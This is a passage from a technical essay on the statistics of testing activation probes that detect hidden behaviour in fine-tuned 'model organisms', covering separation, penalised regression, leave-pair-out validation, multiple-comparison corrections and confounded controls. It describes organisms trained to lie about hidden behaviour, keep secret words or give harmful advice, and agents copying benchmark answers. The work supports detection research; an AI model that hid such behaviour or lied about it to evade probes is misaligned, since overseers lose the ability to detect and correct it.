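$$\ell(\beta)=\sum_i\bigl[y_i\log\pi_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-\pi_i)\bigr].$$

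The twelve mean scores from the example show what goes wrong. If they are the only input and we set π = 0.5 at a score of 0.575, the middle of the gap between the groups, only the slope is left to choose.

| Slope | Log-likelihood | Probability of all twelve labels | π for organism 6, which scored 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.32 | 0.02% | 50% |
| 10 | −3.34 | 3.5% | 59% |
| 100 | −0.06 | 94% | 97% |
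| 1,000 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A steeper slope always fits better, because every organism and every control is on the correct side of 0.575. As the slope increases, the log-likelihood approaches zero but never reaches it, so no finite slope is best.

Albert and Anderson proved in 1984 that at least one coefficient estimate is infinite exactly when the data are separated, meaning that the two groups don't overlap. *Jeffreys-prior penalty, finiteness and shrinkage in binomial-response generalized linear models* (Kosmidis and Firth, 2018) defines two kinds of separation. Separation is complete if some combination of the inputs is positive for every positive case and negative for every negative case. It is quasi-complete if the same holds except that some cases lie exactly on the boundary, where the combination is zero.

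Software often returns finite numbers anyway. Kosmidis and Firth fitted a logistic model of team strength to 262 basketball games, in which the Philadelphia 76ers had lost all 17 of theirs. A standard R function estimated Philadelphia's strength at −19.24 relative to the San Antonio Spurs, with a standard error of 845, and gave no warning. Both numbers should be infinite. Taken literally, they imply no evidence of a difference between a team that had lost every game and one that had won 13 out of 17. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion* calls such estimates "rather arbitrary", since they depend on when the software stops searching.

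With a single input, this makes the probabilities meaningless but does not affect the AUC, because every positive slope ranks the models in the same order. With thousands of inputs, the ranking is also undetermined, because infinitely many directions separate the twelve training models, and these directions can rank a thirteenth model very differently.

### Penalties and priors

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty that grows with the coefficients, so that the total has a maximum at a finite value.

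Firth's method maximises

$$\ell(\beta)+\tfrac12\log\bigl|X^{\top}WX\bigr|,$$

where *X* has one row of inputs per model, including a 1 for the constant, and *W* is a diagonal matrix with the values π(1 − π). As the coefficients grow, the probabilities approach 0 or 1, the determinant shrinks towards zero and its logarithm falls without limit. David Firth devised the penalty in 1993 to reduce bias in the coefficients. Heinze and Schemper found in 2002 that it also kept the estimates finite in separated data, and Kosmidis and Firth later proved that it always does, provided that no input is an exact combination of the others.

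The penalty is easy to follow if the only input is whether a model's score exceeds 0.58. All six organisms score above 0.58, and none of the controls do. Firth's method then amounts to adding half a model to each cell of the two-by-two table that counts organisms and controls above and below that threshold. This gives 6.5 organisms and 0.5 controls above it, so the estimated probability that a model scoring above 0.58 is an organism is 6.5/7, or 93%.

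Ridge regression instead maximises

$$\ell(\beta)-\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{k}\beta_k^2$$

and normally leaves the constant $\beta_0$ out of the penalty. This is equivalent to a Bayesian analysis in which each coefficient has a normal prior with mean zero and variance 1/λ. A prior is weakly informative if it rules out absurdly large coefficients but otherwise has little influence. What counts as large depends on the units, so Šinkovec, Geroldinger and colleagues (2020), in *Tuning in ridge logistic regression to solve separation*, describe a common convention, which rescales continuous inputs to a standard deviation of ½ and gives yes-or-no inputs a range of 1. An alternative is the log-F(1,1) prior, which adds $\beta/2-\log(1+e^{\beta})$ to the log-likelihood for each coefficient.

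For the same alarm, with six hits and no false alarms, the methods give:

| Method | Coefficient of the alarm | Probability that a flagged model is an organism |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Infinite | 100% |
| Ridge, λ = 0.01 | 8.5 | 99% |
| Firth | 5.1 | 93% |
| Log-F(1,1) prior | 4.8 | 92% |
| Normal prior with standard deviation 2.5 (ridge, λ = 0.16) | 4.2 | 89% |
| Ridge, λ = 1 | 1.8 | 71% |

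All six rank flagged models above the rest, so they have the same AUC. Their probabilities range from 71% to 100%, and we cannot tell from the data which is right, because the detector made no mistakes from which to estimate an error rate. When a probe is trained on separated data, the probability it gives depends mostly on the penalty used in training.

The probabilities also depend on the mix of models in the study. The team chose to build equal numbers of organisms and controls, so a figure of 93% applies to a population in which half the models have the hidden behaviour. When the numbers are unequal, Firth's method pulls the average probability slightly towards 50% because it penalises the constant as well, as *Performance of Firth-and logF-type penalized methods in risk prediction* explains. With six organisms, 60 controls and no other inputs, it estimates the share of organisms at 6.5/67,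 or 9.7%, when the true share in the sample is 9.1%. The FLIC correction, which *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) applies, readjusts the constant and leaves the other coefficients alone. This improves calibration without changing the ranking, because every model's score shifts by the same amount.

Firth's method also produces finite standard errors, but they may be unreliable. A given set of inputs allows only finitely many labellings, so the estimate has a largest possible value. Kosmidis and Firth point out that if the true coefficient is far enough above that value, the usual confidence intervals never contain the coefficient, whatever their nominal level.

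Firth's method stops being useful when there are many inputs. With twelve models, eleven inputs and a constant are enough to fit each model separately. The method then assigns a probability of 75% to every model labelled an organism and 25% to every model labelled a control, however the team assigns the labels. With more inputs, the determinant is zero for all coefficients, so the penalty is undefined. A team could use Firth's method to combine two or three detector scores, but not to train a probe on raw activations.

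Ridge regression works with any number of inputs, but the penalty strength λ affects the ranking. With a very strong penalty and equal groups, the probe points along the difference in means. As the penalty weakens, the probe approaches the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. Both directions usually separate the training models, so the training data provide little basis for choosing between them.

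Letting the software choose λ can bring the original problem back. The standard criteria minimize prediction error, and Šinkovec and colleagues show that with separated data this can result in no penalty at all. They propose a criterion based on the estimated error of the coefficients, which always selects some penalty. It is simpler to fix λ before training, or to choose it by nested cross-validation, using only the training models in each round.

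Collecting more data until the groups overlap is another way to get finite estimates. *Bring More Data!* found that this performed adequately but was less efficient than applying Firth's method to the original sample. Overlap would also be an odd goal for a detector, since a good detector should keep separating the groups.

### Holding out whole models

To find out whether a probe works on new models, the team has to test it on models left out of training, even if they used a penalty in training. In leave-one-model-out validation, the team trains the probe on eleven models, scores all 200 transcripts from the twelfth, and repeats this until every model has been left out once.

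Many machine-learning tools split the data by row instead, here by transcript. A random 80/20 split would put about 160 transcripts from each model in the training set and 40 in the test set. Every training run leaves its own quirks in a model's activations, and a probe can learn that transcripts with organism 3's quirks have a positive label. It then classifies organism 3's test transcripts correctly by identifying the model.

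A detector can score well on held-out transcripts from the models it was trained on without detecting hidden behaviour. If all twelve models were benign and the team labelled six of them organisms at random, there would be no hidden behaviour to detect. The AUC on the held-out transcripts could still be close to 1 if the models' quirks were distinctive enough for the detector to recognise each model. Statisticians call this leakage, because information about the test cases has leaked into training.

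Splitting by model does not stop every leak. Korkmaz (2026) presented *bioLeak*, a software package for finding such errors, and simulated 40 patients with three measurements each and inputs that were mostly noise. With each patient's measurements kept together in one fold, the AUC was 0.54. It rose to 0.92 with the same split when Korkmaz added an input calculated from the labels, the share of each patient's measurements that were positive. A team testing a detector could make a similar mistake by using all twelve models to select the most informative activation dimensions before it starts leaving models out. The team has to repeat selection and rescaling in each round, using only the models it trains on.

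Training and testing a detector on the same model is harmless if the model's identity does not predict the label. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate probe for each organism on lies they had prompted it to tell, then tested the probe on the organism's lies about its hidden behaviour. Each organism supplied both kinds of answer, so recognising the organism did not help to tell lies from honest answers. The type of test case also mattered. Their three trained detectors had median AUCs of 0.87 to 0.93 on a broad set of prompted lies, but 0.62 to 0.75 on the trained organisms' lies.

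To support a claim that a probe detects new behaviours, a team should hold out a whole organism family at a time. If the team leaves out only one AuditBench model, the probe still trains on the three others with the same behaviour. Leave-one-family-out validation removes all four from training, but gives 14 rounds instead of 56.

### How leave-one-out can turn a useless detector into a perfect one

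Leaving out one model at a time creates a problem specific to the AUC. The AUC compares organisms with controls, so the team can't calculate it from a single held-out model. Instead, the team has to pool the twelve scores, each from a differently trained probe, and calculate one AUC from them.

A detector that ignores its input and outputs the share of organisms in its training set gets an AUC of 0 when the team tests it by leaving out one model at a time. With six organisms and six controls, leaving out an organism leaves five organisms among the eleven training models, so the held-out organism scores 5/11. A held-out control scores 6/11, so every organism scores below every control.

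A detector that ignores its input should have an AUC of 0.5. An AUC of 0 looks like strong evidence that the detector works in reverse, and flipping its scores would give an AUC of 1. A detector that outputs the share of controls in its training set would also have an AUC of 1. Both perfect scores would come entirely from the validation procedure.

Real classifiers do something similar. A logistic regression that finds little signal predicts roughly the share of positives in its training data, and a ridge penalty moves its predictions closer to that share. *On resampling methods for model assessment in penalized and unpenalized logistic regression* (Geroldinger, Lusa and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with 20 observations of one random variable, five of them randomly labelled positive. The leave-one-out AUC was 0.17 without a penalty and 0 with a ridge penalty.

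They then simulated 12 scenarios with 50 or 100 observations and compared each estimate with the AUC on 100,000 new cases. In the worst scenario, leave-one-out underestimated the AUC of ridge regression by 0.27 on average, and that of unpenalised and Firth regression by about a quarter of that. This bias can reverse a comparison between methods. In a study of 198 people, 29 of whom had diabetes, the leave-one-out AUC was 0.47 for ridge regression and 0.54 for the other two. The other validation methods gave similar results for all three. A team that chose λ by leave-one-out AUC would tend to make the penalty too weak.

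This bias does not affect measures that are calculated separately for each case. Geroldinger and colleagues found almost no bias in the leave-one-out Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

### Leaving out pairs

Airola and colleagues recommended leave-pair-out validation as a solution in *A comparison of AUC estimators in small-sample studies* (2009) and tested it in more detail in *An experimental comparison of cross-validation techniques* (2011). The team testing the detector leaves out one organism and one control, trains the detector on the other ten models, and checks whether the organism gets the higher score. It repeats this for all 36 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs ranked correctly.

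The same probe now scores both members of a pair, so anything that shifts all its scores equally cancels out. The detector that outputs the share of organisms gives 5/10 to both models in every pair. All 36 pairs are ties, so the AUC is 0.5, as it should be. Airola and colleagues found the method almost unbiased, with a variance as low as that of the best alternative.

Leave-pair-out cross-validation takes 36 training runs instead of twelve, but the extra runs add little compute for a probe on stored activations. The estimate applies to a probe trained on five organisms and five controls, so it may slightly understate the performance of a final probe trained on all twelve models. The method also doesn't produce an overall ranking, which is needed to draw an ROC curve. *Tournament leave-pair-out cross-validation for receiver operating characteristic analysis* extends the method to produce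 such a ranking. If the organisms come in families, the team can leave out a whole family along with some of the controls.

Geroldinger and colleagues found that leave-pair-out, repeated five-fold cross-validation and two kinds of bootstrap performed too similarly to identify a best method. They advise checking whether several methods agree. Five-fold cross-validation avoids the problem if the team calculates an AUC within each fold and averages the results. But every fold then needs at least one model organism and one control, and with twelve models each fold has only two or three.

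### What a perfect cross-validated AUC is worth

Suppose the probe ranks all 36 held-out pairs correctly. This is much better evidence than a perfect training fit, but weaker than the same result from a detector that the team fixed in advance. The *p*-value of 1/924 no longer applies, because a probe that adapts to the labels can succeed under more than one labelling. For example, a probe that learns only whether high or low values of a single score indicate an organism gets a perfect result whether the organisms all score highest or all score lowest, so its *p*-value is 2/924.

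More flexible training methods can get a perfect leave-pair-out AUC under more labellings. *A Link between Coding Theory and Cross-Validation with Applications* (Pahikkala, Movahedi and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on how many. With six organisms and six controls, the limit is 132 of the 924 possible labellings, so a method that has learned nothing about hidden behaviour could get a perfect AUC as often as one time in seven. Pahikkala and colleagues consider such a method highly unrealistic, since someone would have to design it to break the test. But when they ran ridge regression and a nearest-neighbour classifier on random data, the AUCs still varied more than the standard rank test assumes.

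With twelve models, the team can calculate the right *p*-value directly. It relabels the models in all 924 possible ways, repeats the training and validation each time, and counts how often the AUC is at least as high as the AUC from the real labels. At 36 fits per labelling, this takes 33,264 fits. Pahikkala and colleagues call the approach cumbersome in general, but fitting a linear probe to ten averaged vectors takes very little time.

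A permutation test has to shuffle labels between whole models, so that all samples from one model share a label. In *Leakage-Safe Machine Learning for Hydrogen Embrittlement Detection in 316L Stainless Steel*, Awais, Yaseen and colleagues (2026) used a similar design, with 31 microscope images from 14 regions of steel, eight untreated and six exposed to hydrogen. They shuffled labels by region instead of by image and reran the whole procedure 500 times. Only three shuffles matched the real balanced accuracy of 0.79, giving a *p*-value of 0.008, which does not account for their choosing the best of six methods.

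A small *p*-value shows that the probe's success depends on the real labels, but it does not give a lower bound on the AUC for new models. The bound from disjoint pairs does not apply here because it requires independent comparisons, and each pair's probe was trained on the models in the other pairs. Pahikkala and colleagues construct an extreme case in which the leave-pair-out AUC is 1 for half of all samples and 0 for the other half, although the method is no better than guessing on average. Without assumptions about the training method, 36 correct pairs can therefore provide no more evidence about the AUC than one correct pair.

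The typical error is easier to estimate than the worst case. Varoquaux (2017), in *Cross-validation failure*, trained linear classifiers on simulated data, tuned so that their true accuracy was 75%, and compared the cross-validated accuracy with the accuracy on 10,000 new cases. Combining these simulations with results from brain-imaging studies, he gives the following ranges, which should contain about 90% of the errors:

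| Sample size | 30 | 100 | 300 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error of cross-validated accuracy, in percentage points | ±15 | ±10 | ±6 | ±3 |

The table does not cover samples as small as twelve models. In the best case, each verdict would be independent and equally likely to be correct, so the number of correct verdicts would follow a binomial distribution. A detector with a true accuracy of 75% would then usually score between 50% and 92% on twelve models. The actual range is probably wider, since the binomial gives only ±7 points at 100 cases, which is narrower than the range in the table.

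Many papers report the spread across folds as an error bar, which understates the uncertainty. The folds share most of their training data, so their results are not independent. Varoquaux found that standard errors calculated from them gave error bars at most 0.7 times as wide as they should have been. In Awais and colleagues' study, the standard deviation across the 14 folds was 0.36. Dividing by √14 would give a standard error of about 0.10, which is too small because the folds are not independent.

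The guarantees of the previous section hold only if the team did not train the detector on the test models. If the team uses half of the twelve models for training, three organisms and three controls remain for the test, and perfect separation of those gives a lower bound of only 0.37. If the team can train the detector on something else, such as prompted lies or another group's published organisms, it can test on all twelve models and the bound stays at 0.61.

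## Choosing the best of many detectors

If the team trained its detector on other data, a perfect score on the twelve models gives a *p*-value of 1/924 and a lower bound of 0.61 on the AUC. Both figures assume the team tested only one detector. Teams usually try several versions and keep the best, which makes these figures overstate the evidence.

### The choices behind one result

Building an activation probe requires many decisions. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), which studies deception probes, uses logistic regression on layer 20, averages the activations over all response tokens except the last five, and sets the penalty strength to 1 after trying other values. A team that considers 32 layers, five token positions and four types of probe already has 640 configurations. It may also try several training prompts and ways of pooling transcript scores.

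Readers can't correct for a search they don't know about. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, studied probes for benchmark contamination (test questions in a model's training data). Braun points out that an earlier probe of this kind used the layer that did best on validation data, with no correction for the search over layers.

The choice of prompt can affect results as much as the choice of probe. *Measured or Real?* (Li and Ni, 2026) compared two small language models on school science questions. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 percentage points with no solved examples in the prompt, but trailed it by 16.6 points with two.

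Two other choices are easy to overlook: the direction of the score and which organisms to keep. If the team can decide after the test whether high or low scores indicate an organism, a useless detector's average AUC rises from 0.50 to 0.64. Now suppose the team trains eight organisms and drops the two with the lowest detector scores, perhaps because it thinks they did not learn the hidden behaviour. A useless detector then has an average AUC of 0.61, and its chance of perfectly separating the remaining six organisms from six controls rises from 0.1% to 0.9% (28 of 3,003 possible orderings). Excluding organisms is fine if the reason has nothing to do with the detector. Cooney and colleagues dropped one organism because it did not lie consistently, which they could check without running a probe.

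### How good the best useless detector looks

If a detector's scores have nothing to do with the hidden behaviour, its AUC averages 0.5 over many studies, with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{m+n+1}{12mn}}=\sqrt{\frac{13}{432}}=0.17$$

for six organisms and six controls. A single useless detector therefore often scores 0.6 or 0.7. The best of several independent ones does much better:

| Useless detectors tried | Average AUC of the best | Chance that the best reaches 0.9 | Chance that at least one separates perfectly |
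|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 7% | 1% |
| 32 | 0.85 | 22% | 3% |
| 100 | 0.91 | 53% | 10% |
| 640 | 0.98 | 99% | 50% |

Real configurations are not independent. Each layer of a language model adds a modest change to the output of the layer before, so a probe that scores well by chance on layer 15 will probably score well on layer 16 too. If the AUCs of 32 useless detectors had a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the best would average about 0.75, and with a correlation of 0.9, about 0.61. A sweep over 32 layers is therefore equivalent to fewer than 32 independent attempts, but how many fewer depends on the data.

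Boulesteix and Strobl (2009), in *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation*, measured the effect on real data with realistic correlations. They took gene measurements from 62 colon tissues and 102 prostate tissues, shuffled the labels so there was nothing to find, and cross-validated 124 variants of ten standard classifiers. The best variant had a median error rate of 31% on the colon data and 41% on the prostate data, compared with 35% and 49% for always guessing the larger group. Most of the bias came from choosing between types of classifier, and tuning their settings added only a moderate amount.

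With the real labels, the best error rate on the colon data was 12% to 13% whether the analysis used 60% of the tissues or 95%. Smaller samples made each classifier worse, but they also made the error estimates more variable, which lowered the minimum across classifiers. These effects roughly cancelled, so a team that reports only its best result may see no sign that its sample is too small.

Selecting the best detector also exaggerates the performance of detectors that work. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, a detector with a true AUC of 0.8 separates six organisms from six controls perfectly in 6.3% of studies. Among 32 independent detectors of that quality, at least one does so in 88% of studies. The team would then report an AUC of 1.0 for a detector whose true AUC is 0.8.

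### Bonferroni and the smallest possible *p*-value

The family-wise error rate is the probability of at least one false positive among all comparisons. With eight independent useless detectors, each tested at the 5% level, it is about a third. The Bonferroni correction tests each detector at 5% divided by the number of comparisons, which keeps the family-wise error rate at 5% or less regardless of how the detectors are correlated.

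In small samples, correcting for multiple comparisons can make significance impossible to reach. With six model organisms and six controls, the smallest *p*-value a one-sided permutation test can give is 1/924. After a Bonferroni correction for more than 46 comparisons, even perfect separation of the two groups is not significant at the 0.05 level.

| Models in each group | Smallest one-sided *p*-value | Most comparisons Bonferroni allows at 5% |
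|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1/20 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/70 | 3 |
| 5 | 1/252 | 12 |
| 6 | 1/924 | 46 |
| 8 | 1/12,870 | 643 |
| 10 | 1/184,756 | 9,237 |

The limit of 46 comparisons falls to 23 if the team also chooses the direction of each score after the test. It falls further if the team can shuffle labels only within blocks of similar models. A guide by NISOX, a neuroimaging statistics site, gives the number of arrangements for a design of the same size, with twelve brain scans in two conditions: 924 with free shuffling, 400 with two blocks of six, 216 with three blocks of four, and 64 with six pairs. If the twelve models came from three base models, with two organisms and two controls each, there would be 216 arrangements, and Bonferroni would allow ten comparisons.

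The correction also makes good detectors harder to find. A single detector chosen in advance needs an AUC of only 0.81 for a *p*-value below 0.05, and a detector with a true AUC of 0.9 has more than an 80% chance of reaching that threshold. After correction for 46 comparisons, the same detector needs an AUC of 1, which it has a 22% chance of reaching.

Choosing the best of several detectors weakens lower bounds on the AUC even more. For the best of *k* detectors, the assumption-free bound from six disjoint pairs falls from $0.05^{1/6}$ to $(0.05/k)^{1/6}$. This gives 0.54 for the better of two detectors, 0.51 for the best of three and 0.48 for the best of four. A team that chooses the best of four therefore cannot rule out an AUC of 0.5 without assumptions about the scores, even with a perfect result. If it assumes normal scores with equal spread, the bound for the best of ten is about 0.60,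 compared with 0.78 for a single detector.

### Holm and Benjamini–Hochberg

Two other corrections start by sorting the *p*-values from smallest to largest. Suppose the team tests eight fixed detectors on the twelve models:

| Detector | AUC | *p*-value | Holm limit | Benjamini–Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.000 | 0.0011 | 0.0063 | 0.0063 |
| B | 0.972 | 0.0022 | 0.0071 | 0.0125 |
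| C | 0.917 | 0.0076 | 0.0083 | 0.0188 |
| D | 0.889 | 0.0130 | 0.0100 | 0.0250 |
| E | 0.861 | 0.0206 | 0.0125 | 0.0313 |
| F | 0.806 | 0.0465 | 0.0167 | 0.0375 |
| G | 0.667 | 0.20 | 0.0250 | 0.0438 |
| H | 0.472 | 0.59 | 0.0500 | 0.0500 |

Without a correction, six detectors are significant. Bonferroni compares every *p*-value with 0.05/8, or 0.0063, and accepts A and B.

Holm's method compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/8, the next with 0.05/7, then 0.05/6 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Here it accepts detectors A, B and C. Like Bonferroni, it controls the family-wise error rate under any kind of correlation, and it never accepts fewer detectors than Bonferroni, so there is no reason to prefer Bonferroni for the test itself. But its first step is the same as Bonferroni's, so with more than 46 comparisons on twelve models, it fails at that step and accepts nothing.

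The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of false positives among the findings. It compares the *i*-th smallest *p*-value with 0.05 × *i*/8, finds the largest *p*-value within its limit, and accepts that detector and every detector with a smaller *p*-value. Here it accepts A to E. On average, up to 5% of the detectors accepted this way may be useless. That is reasonable for a shortlist that the team will test again on new models, but less so for a claim about one detector.

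With 640 configurations, none can pass the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure unless many score well. For example, 14 configurations that separate the twelve models perfectly would be enough, and so would 28 with at most one misordered pair each. Strongly correlated layers can produce that many good scores together. The false discovery rate is an average over studies, so with correlated layers most studies may have no false findings while a few have dozens.

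The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more useful in larger studies. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked 37 open-weight models to judge whether conversations came from a safety test or from ordinary use, and calculated an AUC for each model from up to 500 conversations. Of the 666 pairwise differences in AUC, 381 remained significant after the correction. At a 5% false discovery rate, about 19 of those could be false positives. Bonferroni would have required *p*-values below 0.000075. The formal guarantee for Benjamini–Hochberg covers independent tests and some kinds of positive correlation, but 666 differences calculated from 37 AUCs do not clearly meet either condition.

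The correction does not identify the best model either. Nayan and colleagues warn against ranking the top models, because their confidence intervals overlap. Li and Ni use simultaneous intervals, which are wide enough to cover the gaps between all pairs of models at once with a stated probability, and they treat naming no winner as a valid result. Their guarantee holds only when there are many test items, so it would not help a team comparing detectors on twelve models.

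### Shuffling the labels and recording the best score

Neuroscientists met this problem earlier, because a brain scan contains thousands of small volumes to test. In a famous demonstration, researchers scanned a dead salmon and found apparent brain activity, an error that *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) traces to a missing correction for multiple comparisons. *Nonparametric permutation tests for functional neuroimaging* (2002) explains a correction that takes account of how the comparisons are correlated. For the twelve models it works as follows:

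1. List every configuration the team tried, including any choice of direction.
2. Calculate each configuration's AUC with the real labels, using cross-validation if the detector trains on these models, and record the highest.
3. Assign the six organism labels to a different set of six models, repeat all the training, tuning and validation, and record the highest AUC again. Do this for all 924 labellings.
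4. The *p*-value is the share of labellings, including the real one, with a highest AUC at least as high as the one from the real labels.

The effect of correlation is easy to see for detectors that need no training. Barring ties, each one perfectly separates only one of the 924 labellings, the one that gives the organism labels to its six highest-scoring models. If the best real AUC is 1, the *p*-value is the number of different "top sixes" among the configurations, divided by 924. Suppose 640 configurations produce only 40 different top sixes because neighbouring layers mostly agree. The *p*-value is then 40/924, or 0.04, whereas Bonferroni would give 640/924, or 0.69. If the 640 configurations were independent, they would produce about 462 top sixes and a *p*-value of 0.5.

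At *n* = 12, this test fails when there are more than 46 top sixes, because the AUC cannot exceed 1 and too many labellings tie with the real one. The remedy is to use a statistic with no upper limit, such as a *t*-statistic, which is the difference between the group means divided by its standard error. *Multivoxel Pattern Analysis for fMRI Data* describes this version of the test. In the example, the *t*-statistic is 6.4. If the other configurations were useless and their scores were independent and normally distributed, the *p*-value for the best of 640 would be roughly 0.03 instead of 0.5. The team has to choose the statistic before running the test, because otherwise the choice adds another comparison.

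Whether to retrain the detector for each shuffle depends on where its training data came from. Braun trained probes on the same texts that the test compared, and simulated cases with no contamination. A bootstrap that kept the trained probe fixed gave false positives in up to 9% of cases, while shuffling and retraining gave 2% to 2.5%. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, trained their probe on ordinary prompts and tested it on encoded versions. They took the highest AUC over 64 combinations of layer and token position, and compared it with the highest AUC from each shuffle of the test labels alone. When they shuffled the training labels, the AUCs all fell close to 0.5, which would have made almost any real result look significant. A team should therefore retrain the detector if it learned from the test models' labels, and otherwise keep it fixed.

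Retraining has to include every quantity the team estimated from the data. Braun's method subtracts an estimated baseline, which Braun at first treated as exact in the shuffles. When Braun allowed for the baseline's uncertainty, one result's *p*-value rose from 0.0075 to 0.0745.

A significant result means that the best score is too high for luck alone, but something other than a working detector can still produce it. Braun originally planned to measure how much the probe outperformed a baseline classifier, which saw mainly surface features of the text, and to test the largest difference across all layers. In simulations without contamination, this statistic gave false positives in 3% to 99% of cases, depending on how many features the baseline used. The two sets of text differed in ways unrelated to contamination, and subtracting the baseline's score did not remove the effect of those differences.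 Zhang and colleagues found that 17 of 19 encodings looked readable to one safety classifier when tested with an ordinary label shuffle, but only six did when they shuffled labels among prompts of similar length.

The test is also more informative about the best configuration than about the runners-up. *Measurement Under Selection* (2026) uses the same approach to look for types of question on which language models fail, and notes that this approach controls the family-wise error rate when no effects are real. If some effects are real, controlling the error rate among the remaining comparisons requires further conditions.

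### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation estimates how well the selected detector performs, which the corrections above do not. It repeats the selection inside each round of validation. In leave-pair-out validation, for example, the team chooses a configuration again for each of the 36 held-out pairs, using only the other ten models.

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, simulated two groups of 20 with 6,000 random features and tuned two kinds of classifier by cross-validation. The tuned classifiers were no better than guessing, but their cross-validated error was below 30% in 18.5% of data sets for one kind and 38% for the other. Nested cross-validation, which repeats the tuning within each training set, removed nearly all of the bias. The bias is not always large. In *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of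 probes for whether a language model's answer is correct, ordinary cross-validation gave AUCs of 0.910 for one model and 0.761 for another, compared with 0.905 and 0.788 from nested cross-validation.

At *n* = 12, the difficulty is selecting the right configuration. Suppose one of 640 configurations is perfect and the rest are useless and independent. A useless configuration has a 1/252 chance of perfectly separating five organisms from five controls, so on average two or three will tie with the perfect one. If the team breaks ties at random, it picks the perfect configuration in about 36% of rounds. The nested AUC then averages about 0.68, even though a perfect detector was available. Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of the team's whole procedure, including its poor selection, but not of any one configuration. The rounds may also select different configurations, and the nested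 AUC, like other leave-pair-out results, has no valid lower bound.

### Fixing one configuration in advance

A team that fixes a single configuration before it scores the test models needs no correction. It can still use data to choose that configuration, as long as they are separate from the test data. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares all 32 layers of a model by cross-validation on the training set alone, so the search can't inflate results on the evaluation sets. A team with twelve models could choose a configuration using the same outside data it trains the detector on, such as prompted lies.

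The chosen configuration may not suit the new models. Hollinsworth and colleagues ran a similar check on the training settings of four types of probe. They chose the learning rate and other settings on one large Qwen model, then ran the full search of 16 or 32 combinations on two models from other developers. Across the eight combinations of probe and model, the original choice was still the best in five, second in two, and sixth in one, where its AUC was 0.03 below the best. A good layer or token position may transfer less well than these training settings.

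A team that is unsure which configuration to test can name two or three and apply Holm's method. A perfect score on twelve models easily remains significant after this correction. The team can also combine layers instead of choosing between them. Braun's final test uses a weighted sum of the probe's accuracy across all layers, with weights fixed beforehand, which leaves only one number to test.

The plan should also specify the direction of the score. Luo and Peng (2026), in *Success Is Not Self-Explanatory*, study AI agents that come across the answer to a benchmark question while working on it. Their detector measures how fully a single source covers both the question and the agent's answer, on the theory that high values indicate a copied answer. It had AUCs of 0.93 to 0.97 when one source contained the answer. When the researchers split the information between two sources, the AUC fell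 to 0.376 for one model and 0.142 for another. Reversing the score would have turned 0.142 into 0.858, but Luo and Peng declined to do so because that would answer "a different, post-hoc classification question". The 95% interval for the AUC of 0.142 ran from 0.04 to 0.33, so the reversed detector may well work in that setting, but a fair test would require new cases.

Others can check such a plan if the team preregisters it, recording it publicly, or at least with a date, before collecting the data. For *Contagious Fingerprints* (2026), a study of language models that take on another model's identity, the researchers committed a file with their hypotheses, statistics, directions, thresholds, samples and exclusion rules before generating the data for each stage. They applied Holm's method across the first stage's nine hypotheses and listed the predictions that failed. In the stage on probes,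 they confirmed only one of four hypotheses, with a negligible effect of 1.2 percentage points.

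## Wrong labels and easy comparison groups

Suppose the team fixes one detector in advance, tests it on all twelve models and gets perfect separation. The lower bound of 0.61 then applies to the AUC the detector would have on further organisms and controls made in the same way. Like any confidence interval, it accounts only for sampling error (here, chance variation between training runs), and not for controls that differ from the organisms in some irrelevant way or organisms that lack the behaviour the team meant to give them.

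Training more models fixes neither problem. Suppose the team fine-tuned every organism and none of the controls, and its probe responds to fine-tuning. The probe's true AUC in that comparison is 1. With 600 organisms and 600 distinct controls, perfect separation would give a correct lower bound of 0.995 on the AUC, even though the probe would not detect hidden behaviour.

Six untouched copies of one base model count as only one control because they are the same model. The study therefore has one disjoint pair, and the lower bound is 0.05.

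### Fine-tuning leaves traces

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 model organisms and found that narrow fine-tuning is easy to see in a model's activations. Twenty of the organisms had learned false facts, six gave harmful or reckless advice, six hid a secret word, and one expressed a love of cats. The researchers fed 10,000 random web texts to each organism and to the model it came from. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the texts.

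They then translated the average difference into words. At the most revealing token, between 20% and 80% of the top 20 words were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the kind of organism and the base model. Adding the difference to an organism's activations while it answered ordinary questions produced text resembling its training data. An AI agent that had these results and could send the models five prompts identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of organisms, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 prompts but not the results.

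The web texts were unrelated to the training topics, so the trace appears even when the text doesn't prompt the organism's trained behaviour. Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. All the training examples share a topic, so a model can predict them better by representing that topic all the time. When the researchers replaced the component of an organism's activations along the average difference with the original model's, its predictions got worse on the fine-tuning data but, for two of three models, better on ordinary text. Broad fine-tuning of the kind that produces a chatbot left little or no trace, and mixing unrelated text into the narrow training data removed most of the trace.

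Benign fine-tunes are good controls only if their training resembles that of the model organisms. If the organisms were trained on risky financial advice and the controls on recipes, the probe may be detecting financial content.

| Control models | What a perfect AUC could still reflect |
|---|---|
| Untouched base model | Any fine-tuning |
| Fine-tuned on varied chat data | Narrow fine-tuning, or the organisms' topic |
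| Fine-tuned on harmless data about another topic | The organisms' topic |
| Fine-tuned on harmless data about the same topic, in the same format and amount | Exposure to harmful content, whether or not it changed the model's aims |
| Fine-tuned to show the same behaviour but admit it | Training to deny things, whether or not the model knows it is lying |

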